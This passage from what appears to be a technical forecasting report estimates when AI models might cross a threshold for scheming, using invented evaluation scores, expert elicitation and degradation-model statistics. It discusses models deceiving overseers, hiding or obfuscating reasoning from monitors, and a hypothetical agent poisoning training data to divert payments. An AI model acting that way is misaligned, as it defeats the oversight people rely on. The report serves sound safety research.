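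| τ (logits) | Weight on own scores | Slope | A crosses | B crosses | C crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (single line) | 0% | 1.30 | 3.06 | 3.06 | 3.06 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 1.31 | 3.05 | 3.00 | 3.07 |
| 0.3 | 53% | 1.34 | 3.03 | 2.81 | 3.12 |
| 1.0 | 93% | 1.39 | 2.98 | 2.62 | 3.15 |
| No limit (separate levels) | 100% | 1.40 | 2.96 | 2.58 | 3.16 |

The date of the first crossing moves by almost half a year depending on τ, the true spread in developers' levels, and three developers are too few to estimate τ precisely. Their estimated levels have a standard deviation of 0.41 logits. Even if we knew each level exactly, a 95% interval for τ would run from half that figure to six times it. Allowing for noise in the estimated levels gives a best guess of about 0.3 logits, and zero remains plausible.

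The forecaster must therefore use a prior, an assumption about how much developers differ that comes from outside the six scores. The first crossing falls near year 3.0 under a prior that favours small differences and near year 2.6 under one that favours large differences. With 30 developers, the forecaster could estimate the differences mostly from the data. With only three, careful forecasters who use the same method and scores can disagree by several months because their priors differ, so each should publish the prior and show the date under another one.

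*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of model to families of open models. Each family gets a random level on each of several skills, and all families share the same response to model size and training data. The paper proves that the estimates converge to the true values as the number of families grows, even if each family stays small. That result doesn't help a forecaster with only three developers. Adding more models from A, B and C would sharpen the estimates of their levels and the slope but reveal little about how developers in general differ.

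Small model families are common. *Sloth* (2024), which also uses family information to predict scores, quotes an earlier paper's complaint that researchers often fit a family's scaling curve to only three to five models.

### How much real developers differ

A prior could come from a larger study of another ability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. It regresses the logit of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against the logarithm of the model's training compute, its release period and its developer. Apart from the compute term, this is the separate-levels fit applied to many more models.

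Differences between developers accounted for 14% to 34% of the differences in scores, depending on which models the sample included. The estimated levels of the ten main developers have a standard deviation of 0.36 logits. Among the larger models, the standard deviation was 0.27 logits across nine developers. If a precursor to scheming varied between developers by the full 0.36 logits, B would cross the threshold at about year 2.8.

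These figures are only a rough guide. They describe differences at equal compute, while the invented levels compare models from the same date and so include differences in compute. The study's levels for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI lie within 0.15 logits of each other, but each has a standard error of about 0.7, which is too large to tell which of these developers is ahead. The figures also measure general knowledge, which may be a poor proxy for deception.

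Differences between models from the same developer matter just as much. Mertens and colleagues found that compute, period and developer left 32% to 47% of the variation unexplained. After allowing for all three, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute to do as well as models at the 90th. They estimate that a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 logits, so this gap is nearly 1.3 logits, the amount the single line gains in a year. On a mathematics test, the gap grew to 186 times as much compute, perhaps because some developers had targeted mathematics. The invented models typically lie only 0.12 logits from their developers' lines, which is another sign that the interval of 0.97 to 1.83 is too narrow.

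The standard errors are clustered by developer to allow for correlation among models from the same developer. Clustering needs many developers to work well, and with only three the standard errors would tend to be too small.

A common slope is also an assumption, but it often improves prediction when data are scarce. For example, METR's success curves predict held-out results better when all models share one steepness, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* confirms this on 11 of 12 measures. Steepness is a different slope from the gain per year, and the curves measure a different ability from scheming, but the reason for sharing a slope is the same, because the extra flexibility of separate slopes fits noise.

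For evaluation awareness, the evidence for a common slope is poor. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* finds that larger models in the Gemma 2 family are worse at telling tests from real use, with AUROC falling from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In the Qwen 2.5 family, AUROC rises to 0.792 at 3 billion, drops to 0.690 at 7 billion and ends at 0.730 at 32 billion. These slopes are against model size, not date, but a forecaster who saw only two Qwen models could have concluded that the family was improving or getting worse, depending on which two.

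*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports a smoother pattern, but its LLaMA 3.1 family has only two sizes, and a line can always be drawn through two points. A, B and C also have only two scores each, so giving each its own slope would fit all six scores perfectly and leave no way to estimate the error.

### A step for new post-training

Now suppose that B and C, but not A, post-trained their newest models in a new way, such as with reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length before it answers. The third fit adds a one-off step for those two models and drops the developers' levels to save degrees of freedom.

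The slope can now come only from differences in date among the four models without the new post-training and between the two with it. The same sums as before, calculated within each group and added together, give

b = (0.595 − 0.020) / (0.59 + 0.08) = 0.86

The step is 0.67 logits, with a standard error of 0.63. The standard error of the slope rises to 0.50, and with three degrees of freedom the interval for the slope runs from −0.73 to 2.44. This interval includes zero, so the six models are no longer enough to establish a trend. A line with the estimated slope of 0.858, drawn from the two newest models' average of −0.25 at year 1.6, reaches the threshold at 1.6 + 1.75/0.858, or year 3.64.

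This doesn't mean that progress has stopped. Post-training is a confounder because it affects the scores and only the two newest models had it. Once the fit includes a step for post-training, only 31% of the variation in release dates is left to estimate the slope.

Developer levels and the step can also account for some of the same differences in scores. When the equation includes both, A's gain of 1.3 logits sets the slope, because A is the only developer whose two models had the same kind of post-training. B and C changed their post-training and gained an average of 1.45 logits, so the step is 0.15 logits, down from 0.67 in the third fit. B's crossing is then at year 2.65. If this version is right, the step in the third fit mostly reflected B's and C's levels. But this fit has only one degree of freedom left, and the interval for the slope, −1.4 to 4.0, is too wide to be useful.

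### One-off steps or part of the trend

Post-training can produce a step in general ability. In Epoch AI's table of scores, DeepSeek-V3 has 133.1 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, released 25 days later, has 139.7. Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model on the same day in July 2025, and the "Thinking" version scored 5.7 points higher than the "Instruct" version. Epoch puts progress among models without reasoning at 6 points a year, so each gap equals about a year of progress at that rate. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from a roughly tenfold increase in training compute.

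Forecasters disagree about how to handle such a step. Some argue that it was a one-time gain and should be removed before extrapolating. Ge and colleagues treat basic ability and reasoning as separate technologies, each of which improves quickly and then levels off, and multiply the two. They show mathematically that progress from a series of such technologies can look like steady exponential growth as long as new ones keep arriving, but levels off after the last one. On this view, METR's extrapolation assumes further breakthroughs.

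Ge and colleagues present levelling off as plausible but not established. They fitted METR's software data with more parameters than METR used and measured the fit on the same data. Their model predicted that gains from reasoning would start to slow in June 2026. Epoch's index was still rising in a straight line up to then, but those data are too early to test the prediction.

The opposing view is that the trend is made up of steps like this one. Developers constantly look for new methods, and the long-run line already averages over the ones they found. A forecast that removes the latest step and assumes no more will come leaves out part of the normal pace of progress.

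A third possibility is that reasoning changed the trend's slope as well as its level. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to older models on four measures and compared how well they predicted newer models. On three measures, including METR's time horizon, separate lines for models with and without reasoning did best. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, an index built from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and one straight line fitted it best.

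Forum writers have drawn different conclusions from the faster pace. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

It isn't certain that reasoning caused the acceleration. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* finds a break in METR's series in early 2024, months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September. When the writer refitted the data thousands of times with a fifth of the models missing, most of the breaks fell between February and May 2024, but some fell as early as the start of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration in April 2024 on its own index and in October 2024 on METR's. Commenters on the forum post suggested that developers were already using reinforcement learning on coding before they sold models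 as reasoners. Epoch AI also notes that longer reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power at the time of use all arrived within a few months, so a single yes-or-no label for "reasoning" combines several changes.

Much of the disagreement comes down to how often new steps will arrive. If steps of size c arrive every T years on top of an underlying slope b, the long-run slope is

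b + c/T

In the invented data, b is 0.86 and c is 0.67, so a new step every 18 months would give a long-run slope of 1.3. The single line therefore amounts to assuming that an improvement as large as the latest post-training arrives about that often. The forecast of year 3.64 assumes that no such improvement arrives before then, and one more step of the same size soon after today would bring it forward to year 2.85. Neither assumption looks safe as a default, and a forecaster who reports only one of the dates is relying on one of them.

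It is also unclear whether the recent step applies to scheming. The three measures that accelerated cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose results are harder to check. Deceiving an overseer is presumably such a task, and developers don't set out to train it. But better planning and reasoning could improve it as a side effect, so a forecaster can't assume that the step for scheming is the same size as for software, or that it is zero.

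### Data that would separate the explanations

The most direct evidence would come from paired checkpoints, saved copies of the same model from before and after post-training. Both copies have the same size, initial training data and developer, so any difference in their scores comes from post-training or measurement error.

Suppose such pairs showed that the new post-training added exactly 0.67 logits. The forecaster could subtract this from the two newest scores and fit a single line to all six. The slope would still be 0.86 and the crossing would still be at year 3.64, but the slope's interval would narrow to 0.19 to 1.53. This excludes zero, so there would again be evidence of a trend. If the pairs showed no step, the forecast would return to year 3.06. In practice, one pair on a 40-task test could have an error of nearly half a logit, so the evaluator would need several pairs or a longer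 test.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies this design to a real precursor, evaluation awareness. It follows the open Olmo3 models from the base model through fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and training to reason. It measures whether a model internally represents the difference between tests and real use, whether it mentions the difference, and whether the difference affects what it writes. In all six models tested, four of them from outside the Olmo3 family, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

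A base model often doesn't follow instructions, so it may fail a written test of an ability it already has. In a comparison of paired checkpoints, post-training would then appear to create the ability when it only made the ability easier to see. Comparing the written score with a measure of internal activations can reveal this. The distinction matters for a threat forecast because an ability that was already there might appear in use before it appears in the written score.

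One pair of checkpoints gives the size of a step at only one date, so an evaluator needs pairs from several generations, preferably from one developer, to tell a one-off step from a steeper trend. A constant gap between checkpoints would point to a one-off step, and a growing gap would mean that post-training is adding to the slope. If reasoning models gain 14 points a year on Epoch's index and others gain 6, the gap should widen by about 4 points in six months. The DeepSeek and Qwen pairs are six months apart, and their gaps are 6.6 and 5.7 points. This looks more like a constant step, but the pairs come from different developers, the models within each pair may differ in more than post-training, and the error in the comparison is over 3 points.

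Several models from one developer would also help estimate that developer's level, particularly if some had the new post-training and some didn't. In the invented data, only A has more than one model, and the analysis depends entirely on its single gain of 1.3 logits. If B released a model without the new post-training, or A released one with it, the forecaster could start to separate the developer's effect from that of the post-training. Outside evaluators can run such comparisons on open models, but only the developers have the earlier checkpoints needed to run them on the closed models most likely to cross the threshold first.

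## Setting the threshold as a range

The trend lines so far ran to a threshold of 79% or 82%, but nobody has measured where the threshold is. People who ask for it may mean either the score below which a developer can credibly argue that a model is unable to scheme successfully, or the score above which the model probably could. In the range between those two scores, nobody can show that a model is safe or that it is dangerous.

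### What an inability argument requires

The lower score comes from what Balesni and colleagues call a scheming inability argument. If a model fails tests of the basic ability to scheme, the developer argues that it can't cause harm by scheming. The argument holds only if the developer has listed every relevant ability, the tests cover the whole list, the tasks are realistic enough to predict behaviour in use, and the testers have elicited close to the model's best performance. Doubt about any of these conditions lowers the score at which the argument stops working, because the developer must allow for what the tests missed.

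The worked example is a hypothetical agent that prepares training data for other models at an AI company. The agent could poison the data so that customers' payments go to a wallet it controls. It does well on tests of visible scheming reasoning, in which the plan appears in the model's output. That would be acceptable if someone read all the output, but nobody will, so the developer can't claim inability. The developer then tries to claim harm inability, meaning that even a scheming model couldn't do the damage. This claim also fails, because the agent succeeds about half the time when told to carry out the attack in a simulation.

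The first argument fails partly because the agent's job lets it write out intermediate steps. The same model might pass in a job that didn't. The lower score therefore applies to a model in a particular use, and a developer who uses one model in several ways may need several thresholds. Balesni and colleagues give no score for any of them, and list meaningful capability thresholds as a topic that still needs research.

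The current version of Google's framework, 3.1, has a formal threshold that resembles the lower score. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced an approach to deceptive alignment that involved checking models for a baseline level of instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out which steps would serve a goal. The September 2025 framework kept this approach, but Google described the levels as exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 replaces the instrumental reasoning levels with the level for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when human control "cannot be ruled out as being significantly undermined".

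The phrase "cannot be ruled out" puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a model anywhere in the band has reached the level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, calls the wording notably vague and notes that it is unclear which evaluations would decide the matter. The level is a "tracked" one, meant for significant harm, and Google has set no "critical" level for severe harm from stealth.

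Google can still release a model that reaches the level. It can accept the risk if its mitigations are good enough, or if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. The second route depends on predicting how the model will behave rather than on showing what it is capable of. Balesni and colleagues thought the science behind such predictions was too immature to support a safety case on its own.

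### Asking experts

Structured elicitation can produce a range from a panel of experts without letting the most confident member decide it. In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), they discuss their first estimates, then give second ones in private. A facilitator might ask, "If a model passes 80% of these tests, what is the chance that it could sabotage a month's work without current monitoring catching it?"

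Suppose that three experts put the threshold for the invented models at pass rates of 62%, 82% and 92%, which are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 logits. Each attaches a standard deviation of 0.58 logits to the estimate. The variance of the pooled belief is the average variance within experts plus the variance between them:

0.58² + 0.67 ≈ 1.0

The pooled threshold therefore has a mean of 1.5 logits and a standard deviation of 1.0, and most of the spread comes from disagreement among the experts. They have probably read the same few papers and differ over how to interpret them, rather than making independent measurements with random error. A forecaster who treated their three answers as independent measurements would divide 0.58 by √3 and report a standard deviation of 0.33, which is probably too small.

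Elicitation also assumes that the experts know something about the question. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for biological weapons, where sophisticated modern attacks have almost never happened and experts have to reason about hypothetical ones. A panel can sharpen its estimates and put intervals on them, but it has no record of outcomes to check them against. In cybersecurity, experts can use breach reports and vulnerability databases to correct a bad estimate. Scheming looks more like biology in this respect, with the added difficulty that a successful case would be hidden.

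### The probability of danger at each score

The pooled belief can also be drawn as a curve. If the threshold has a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1.0, the probability that a model with score y has already passed it is

P(danger | y) = Φ((y − 1.5) / 1.0)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Pass rate | Logit score | Probability that the model is past the threshold |
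|---|---|---|
| 21% (A's newest model) | −1.3 | 0.3% |
| 30% | −0.8 | 1% |
| 45% (B's newest model) | −0.2 | 4.5% |
| 46% | −0.1 | 5% |
| 62% | 0.5 | 16% |
| 82% | 1.5 | 50% |
| 96% | 3.1 | 95% |

The central 90% credible interval for the threshold runs from a pass rate of 46% to 96%. A developer willing to accept a 5% chance of being wrong can argue that a model is incapable of scheming if its pass rate is no higher than 46%. A model with a pass rate above 82% is probably dangerous. B's newest model scores just under 46%, which implies a 4.5% probability that it has crossed the threshold. Allowing for the score's standard error of 0.32 logits raises that probability to 5.3%, which is over the 5% limit.

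A stricter developer has to rely on the tail of the distribution, which nobody can estimate well. At a tolerance of 1%, the argument stops holding at a pass rate of 30%. If the distribution had the same middle 90% but fatter tails, such as a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the argument would stop holding at 16%, and A's newest model would fail as well. A panel probably could not tell those two shapes apart.

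At the top of the range, the problem is instead that the test is too easy. A model with a true pass rate of 96% would pass all 40 tasks of the invented test about one time in five, so the test can't reliably distinguish between the highest pass rates in the threshold distribution. A forecaster who expects to need scores that high should add harder tasks now, while there are still weaker models to calibrate them on.

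The curve can represent either uncertainty about a single threshold shared by all models or variation in whether models with the same score can scheme. For a single model, both readings give the same probability. For three models that each pass half the tasks, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 7% if they share a threshold and 19% if each has its own, drawn independently. Differences in post-training probably make thresholds vary somewhat between models, so the true chance is presumably between these two figures.

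Finally, the curve rises to 100%, which assumes that some score on this precursor is always enough. A model that can recognize every test may still be unable to plan. If the forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that some other ability will remain the obstacle, the curve should level off at 80%.

### Comparison with human performance

A forecaster who distrusts panels might set the threshold at human level. People deceive their employers with ordinary abilities, so a model that matched a competent person at recognizing tests and hiding its intentions could presumably do the same. This threshold is appealing because human performance can be measured, as with the human baseline for evaluation awareness.

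The approach assumes that human-level performance on the test means human-level performance at the real task, but in biology, models have passed experts on a test without an equally clear change in the danger. Leading models score about 52% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, while experts score about 22%. But Anterola and colleagues describe the measured help that models give with the full process of making a weapon as low and uncertain, because physical and practical obstacles remain.

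"Human level" is also a range. METR's time horizon, which measures software ability and not scheming, uses timings from skilled professionals, and METR notes that top engineers would be faster. Reasonable differences in how to record the timings could change a horizon by more than a factor of 1.25. The choice of task matters far more, since horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Similarly, a model could be superhuman at spotting a test from its wording and still be poor at keeping a false story consistent for a week.

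The threshold also depends on how reliably the model must succeed. METR observes that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and scheming could require similar reliability. If a plan has ten steps and an overseer catches any failure, a model that succeeds at each step 79% of the time completes the plan 9% of the time. Raising the success rate per step to 96% raises the completion rate to 66%. But if failed attempts go unnoticed, a model with a 5% chance per attempt will probably succeed within 14 attempts. The same precursor score can therefore be harmless or more than sufficient for scheming, depending on how many chances the model gets and what happens when it fails.

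### Tests of the full task

A more direct method is to simulate the whole task, run models with different precursor scores through it, and find the score at which they start to succeed. Telling the models to attempt the attack, as in the worked example from Balesni and colleagues, separates ability from willingness. The method depends on the simulation being realistic and on future models showing the same relation between precursor score and success.

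The closest published data come from hacking. Folkerts and colleagues built a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Anterola and colleagues collect the results:

| Model | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
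| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 6 of 10 |

If average steps are the precursor, the threshold for completing any attacks seems to lie between 16 and 22 steps, but no model's average falls inside that range. The two models at 22 steps have success rates of 20% and 60%. With ten attempts each, this difference could be chance, or the average number of steps could leave out something important. Anterola and colleagues list the models without a complete attack as having a success rate below 5%, but ten failures are too few to show that. A model with a 25% success rate would still fail all ten attempts in about one test out of 18.

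For scheming, an evaluator would have to run such a test on models that probably can't yet do the full task, and would see mostly zeros. One way round this is to break the task into parts. By Balesni and colleagues' definition, a model must recognize the oversight and then manage at least one of three responses: playing along, evading it, or changing the overseer's goals. If the parts are independent, the probability of success is

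P = p₀ · [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)]

where p₀ is the probability of recognizing the situation and the others are the probabilities of managing each response. With p₀ at 80% and each response at 30%, P is 53%. An evaluator who had tested only one of the three responses would have put it at 24%, and set the threshold too high.

Such products can be badly wrong. Anterola and colleagues estimated the success rate of one type of network attack in two ways. Multiplying the probabilities of its phases, which they took from a ransomware study, gave 8.4%. The simulated network gave 60% for Claude Mythos Preview. They call the sevenfold difference an open modelling question. On a logit scale, the difference is 2.8, nearly three times the standard deviation of the invented threshold.

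### Thresholds derived from expected harm

Anterola and colleagues wanted minimum thresholds that outsiders could apply to every leading company. They didn't derive one for scheming, but their attempts in three other areas show what deriving one requires.

For cyberattacks, they calculate expected annual harm as the number of attempts times the probability of success times the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion in harm a year. A model crosses their proposed threshold when its rate of complete attacks on the simulated network is distinguishable from zero, given a fixed computing budget and a number of trials set in advance. The threshold doesn't use the $68 billion estimate.

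Requiring the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero lets a single successful attack trip the threshold, although the requirement is meant to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result. The number of trials is therefore part of the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 5% would trip it in 40% of tests with ten trials and 87% of tests with 40 trials.

For biological weapons, they conclude that no defensible threshold is possible yet. Such a threshold would apply when the simulated increase in an attacker's chance of success exceeds a set ratio, such as two, at the 90th percentile. The expert estimates needed to run the simulations don't exist. For automated AI research, they base the threshold on the rate of progress instead of harm, and propose a rate at least five times the earlier trend for at least three months.

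They are open about which inputs are weak:

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Worldwide harm from cybercrime | Outside estimate of $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| Division of that harm among types of attack | Their own assumption, chosen to add up to the total |
| Effect of restricting access to a model | Their own assumption, without a source |
| Expert estimates for biological attacks | Proposed but not carried out |
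| Whether AI caused a speed-up in AI research | Open question |

The assumption about restricting access determines whether a limited release is acceptable, and it is among the inputs with the least evidence. The paper also reports single figures and leaves calculating with ranges to later work. A threshold for scheming would have similar inputs, but probably fewer of them would come from outside estimates.

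### The horizon an automated coder needs

The best documented AI forecast with an uncertain threshold is about software ability, not scheming. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will become an automated coder, able to replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. It starts from METR's time horizons, so it requires an estimate of the horizon such a coder would have. The forecasters call their estimate a guess, and they vary such guesses across simulations.

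The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asks whether a horizon of one month at 80% success is enough, or whether 100 years are needed. The two are about ten doublings apart, or more than three years of progress at four months per doubling. In 2026 he cut his own estimate of the required horizon from three years to one. That cut of 1.6 doublings brings the crossing forward by about six months at the same pace, or by nearly 11 months at the older pace of 207 days per doubling.

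The requirement is hard to specify for several reasons. Kokotajlo believes that the people METR timed on longer tasks were more skilled than those it timed on shorter ones, so a doubling may not mean the same thing at every point on the scale. METR's tasks are also self-contained, while most human projects that last months involve other people. Writing for METR, a lead author on its original paper asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager or someone who works entirely alone. He thinks the question has no right answer, because none of the tasks involve repeated interaction with a person.

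The threshold also depends on the trend. When Kokotajlo considers replacing the model's accelerating curve with a steady exponential, he doubts that he should keep the required horizon fixed, because the change alters how he interprets long horizons. A forecaster who samples the threshold and the trend independently would therefore get some combinations that no one believes. The same could happen with a scheming precursor if a new scoring method changed both the slope of the trend and the meaning of a high score.

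If the data existed, Kokotajlo would prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, because that is closer to the outcome he cares about. The equivalent for scheming would be a series of results on full sabotage tasks. The threshold would still be uncertain, but less of the uncertainty would come from judging how much of a threat a test score represents.

### Thresholds that move with oversight

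The ability a model needs to scheme successfully depends on how its output is monitored. Balesni and colleagues distinguish visible scheming reasoning from obfuscated reasoning, which a monitor reading the output could miss, and hidden reasoning, which produces no visible output. Visible reasoning is enough if nobody reads the output, but the threshold is higher if a reliable monitor reads everything, because the model must then be able to obfuscate or hide its reasoning.

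Suppose that better monitoring raises the invented threshold by m logits a year from today. The time left is then the present gap divided by the difference between the two speeds:

time left = (θ − y) / (b − m)

The single line is at −0.13 logits today and rises by 1.3 a year. With a fixed threshold of 1.5, the crossing is 1.26 years away. If better monitoring raises the threshold by 0.3 logits a year, the crossing is 1.63 years away. If worse monitoring lowers it at the same rate, the crossing is 1.02 years away. If monitoring improved enough to raise the threshold by 1.3 logits a year or more, the line would never reach it.

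It is optimistic to assume that oversight will improve steadily. A switch to models that do most of their reasoning internally would make hidden reasoning easier and could suddenly lower the threshold. A forecast that includes future improvements in oversight also depends on someone making them, and those people may be using the forecast to decide whether the improvements are needed.

Google defines its critical levels for a model without additional mitigations, so better monitoring doesn't move them. A model crosses such a threshold when precautions become necessary. If the threshold instead takes present oversight into account, the model crosses it when present precautions stop being enough, which is usually later. Either date is reasonable to forecast, but panel members who have different ones in mind will seem to disagree more than they do.

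### Thresholds chosen after seeing the trend

A forecaster who has already fitted the trend knows what date each threshold implies. Raising the hypothetical threshold from 79% to 82% seems minor but delays the crossing by eight weeks. Raising it further to 92% delays the crossing by another nine months, and the evidence in this section would not rule out a threshold that high. A developer with a release planned has a reason to prefer the higher threshold, and a campaigner for regulation has a reason to prefer the lower one. These preferences can influence their choices even if both are honest.

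Companies do revise thresholds as models approach them. Google uses alert thresholds to warn that a model may be near a critical level. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges it still far from the critical level, Google may update the alert threshold. It may also adjust the thresholds if progress is so fast that the safety buffer is no longer adequate. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that many existing models already met a literal reading of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and said it would probably revise the wording. The wording may well have been poor, but when a company changes a definition after seeing the result, outsiders can't easily tell whether the new definition is better or just more convenient.

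Anterola and colleagues' threshold for cyberattacks has this weakness, since they proposed it after seeing which models had completed the simulated attack. They are stricter about AI research, where they insist that the baseline rate of progress come from a fixed period. They put Anthropic's baseline at 16 points a year on a capability index, so the fivefold trigger is about 82 points a year. With Claude Mythos Preview, the pace reached 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the baseline. If Anthropic then adopted 44 as the new baseline, the trigger would rise to 218, and progress could keep accelerating without ever reaching it.

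The simplest protection is to write down the threshold distribution, and the reasons for it, before anyone scores the next model. Ideally, experts should give their estimates without seeing the trend. New evidence about the threshold should still change the distribution. For example, if evaluators establish beyond doubt that a model with a pass rate of 62% can't scheme, and all models share one threshold, the forecaster can remove the 16% of probability below that score. The mean then rises from 1.5 to 1.8 logits, and the standard deviation falls from 1.0 to 0.8.

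That is a modest shift for very strong evidence, and real evidence will usually be weaker. For example, a year without trouble from a model that scores 62% doesn't prove that the model can't scheme. It may not have been disposed to, or it may have schemed without anyone noticing.

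## Combining the trend and the threshold into a distribution of dates

The single line through the six invented models and the threshold it has to reach are both uncertain. In the pooled expert belief, the threshold is 1.5 logits with a standard deviation of 1.0. Combining the two uncertainties gives a median crossing date of year 3.06, about 15 months from today, and a 39% probability of crossing within a year.

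### The probability of a crossing by a given date

Engineers face a similar problem when they predict how long a part will last, such as when a tyre's tread will become too thin to be safe. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models* (Clark, Min and colleagues, 2025) reviews the standard methods, which combine a path of wear with a failure threshold to get a distribution of failure times. The engineers choose the threshold in advance, such as a 10% rise in the current a laser needs, and can watch many units wear out. Their failure times vary because the lasers differ. The invented models have one trend and one crossing date, so the spread in that date comes only from our uncertainty about the trend and the threshold.

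At time t, the fitted line has the height

m(t) = ȳ + b · (t − t̄)

where ȳ is the average score, t̄ is the average release date and b is the slope. The error in that height has the variance

V(t) = s² · (1/n + (t − t̄)² / Sxx)

Here s is the typical distance of a score from the line (0.41 logits), n is the number of models, and Sxx is the sum of the squared differences between each model's date and the average date (2.14). The 1/n term accounts for error in the line's height at the average date, and the other term accounts for error in its slope.

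Now let the threshold have a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let its error be independent of the line's. The line's height minus the threshold then also has a normal distribution, with mean m(t) − μ and variance V(t) + σ². The line is above the threshold when this difference is positive, so

P(crossed by t) = Φ( (m(t) − μ) / √(V(t) + σ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Shat and Schwabe (2021), in *Optimal Time Plan in Accelerated Degradation Testing*, derive the same formula for products that wear along straight lines. They know the threshold exactly, so σ² drops out.

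The derivation works because it replaces a ratio (the crossing date) with a difference. *An introduction on the multivariate normal-ratio distribution* (2023) uses the same step and relies on the denominator having little chance of being negative. The denominator here is the slope. A line with a negative slope could be above the threshold at time t but falling, which doesn't count as a crossing. The single line's slope is 4.6 standard errors above zero, so this possibility hardly affects the result.

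For a date one year from today, year 2.8, the line's height is −1.3 + 1.299 × 1.9, or 1.17 logits. The variance of its error is 0.172 × (1/6 + 1.9²/2.14), or 0.32. The probability of a crossing is therefore

Φ( (1.17 − 1.5) / √(0.32 + 1.0) ) = Φ(−0.29) = 39%

| Date | Height of the line (logits) | Standard deviation of that height | Probability of a crossing by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today (year 1.8) | −0.13 | 0.31 | 6% |
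| In six months | 0.52 | 0.43 | 18% |
| In one year | 1.17 | 0.56 | 39% |
| In two years | 2.47 | 0.84 | 77% |
| In three years | 3.77 | 1.12 | 93% |

The distribution starts at 6% because nobody can rule out that models have already crossed the threshold. This is close to the 5.3% probability that B's newest model is past the threshold. The two should be close, because that model scores about as high as the trend line does today.

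### The same calculation by simulation

A simulation gives the same answer and is easier to adapt, for example to a threshold distribution with fat tails. Clark and colleagues trace the approach to a 1993 paper by Lu and Meeker, who were among the first to use repeated measurements of wear in this way. For the single line, the steps are:

1. Draw the line's height at the average date, year 0.9, from a normal distribution with mean −1.3 and standard deviation s/√n, or 0.17.
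2. Draw the slope from a normal distribution with mean 1.30 and standard deviation 0.28.
3. Draw the threshold from a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1.0.
4. If the slope is positive, the crossing date is 0.9 + (threshold − height)/slope. If that date is in the past, record the crossing as having already happened.
5. If the slope is zero or negative, compare the line's height today with the threshold. If the line is above it, record the crossing as having already happened. Otherwise record "never".
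6. Repeat at least 10,000 times. The probability of a crossing by a given date is the share of all draws, including the "nevers", that cross by then. For the median and other percentiles, sort the draws by date and put the "nevers" last.

With 10,000 draws, the one-year probability will usually be within a percentage point of the exact 39%.

Without step 5, a program would count some trends that never reach the threshold as having already crossed it. When the slope is negative and the threshold is above the line, the formula in step 4 divides a positive gap by a negative slope and returns a date in the past. Deleting these draws is also wrong, because it makes the forecast conditional on a crossing and therefore too early.

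*Experimental Designs for Accelerated Degradation Tests Based on Linear Mixed Effects Models* (2021) defines the special cases similarly, with an infinite failure time if the path never reaches the threshold and a failure time of zero if the path starts above it. The paper sets both cases aside as improbable, which is reasonable for a product that wears steadily. Only about two draws in a million have a negative slope with the single line, but about 4% do with the fit that includes a step for new post-training, whose slope is much less certain.

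Another mistake is to sample the line's height at year 0 and its slope independently. The errors in the two have a correlation of −0.83, because a line that is too steep must start too low to pass through the middle of the data. Ignoring this correlation more than doubles the variance of the line's height at the median crossing date, from 0.40 to 0.84. Sampling the height at the average date of the data instead avoids the problem, because the errors in height and slope are independent at that date.

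The forecaster should report the median crossing date, not the mean. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains that a ratio with a normally distributed denominator has neither a mean nor a variance. A few draws with slopes very close to zero give crossing dates thousands of years away, so the average never converges however many draws the forecaster adds, but the median isn't affected.

### How much each source contributes

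Removing one source of uncertainty at a time shows what each contributes to the 90% interval for the crossing date.

| Uncertainty included | 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Trend only | 2.5 to 4.3 |
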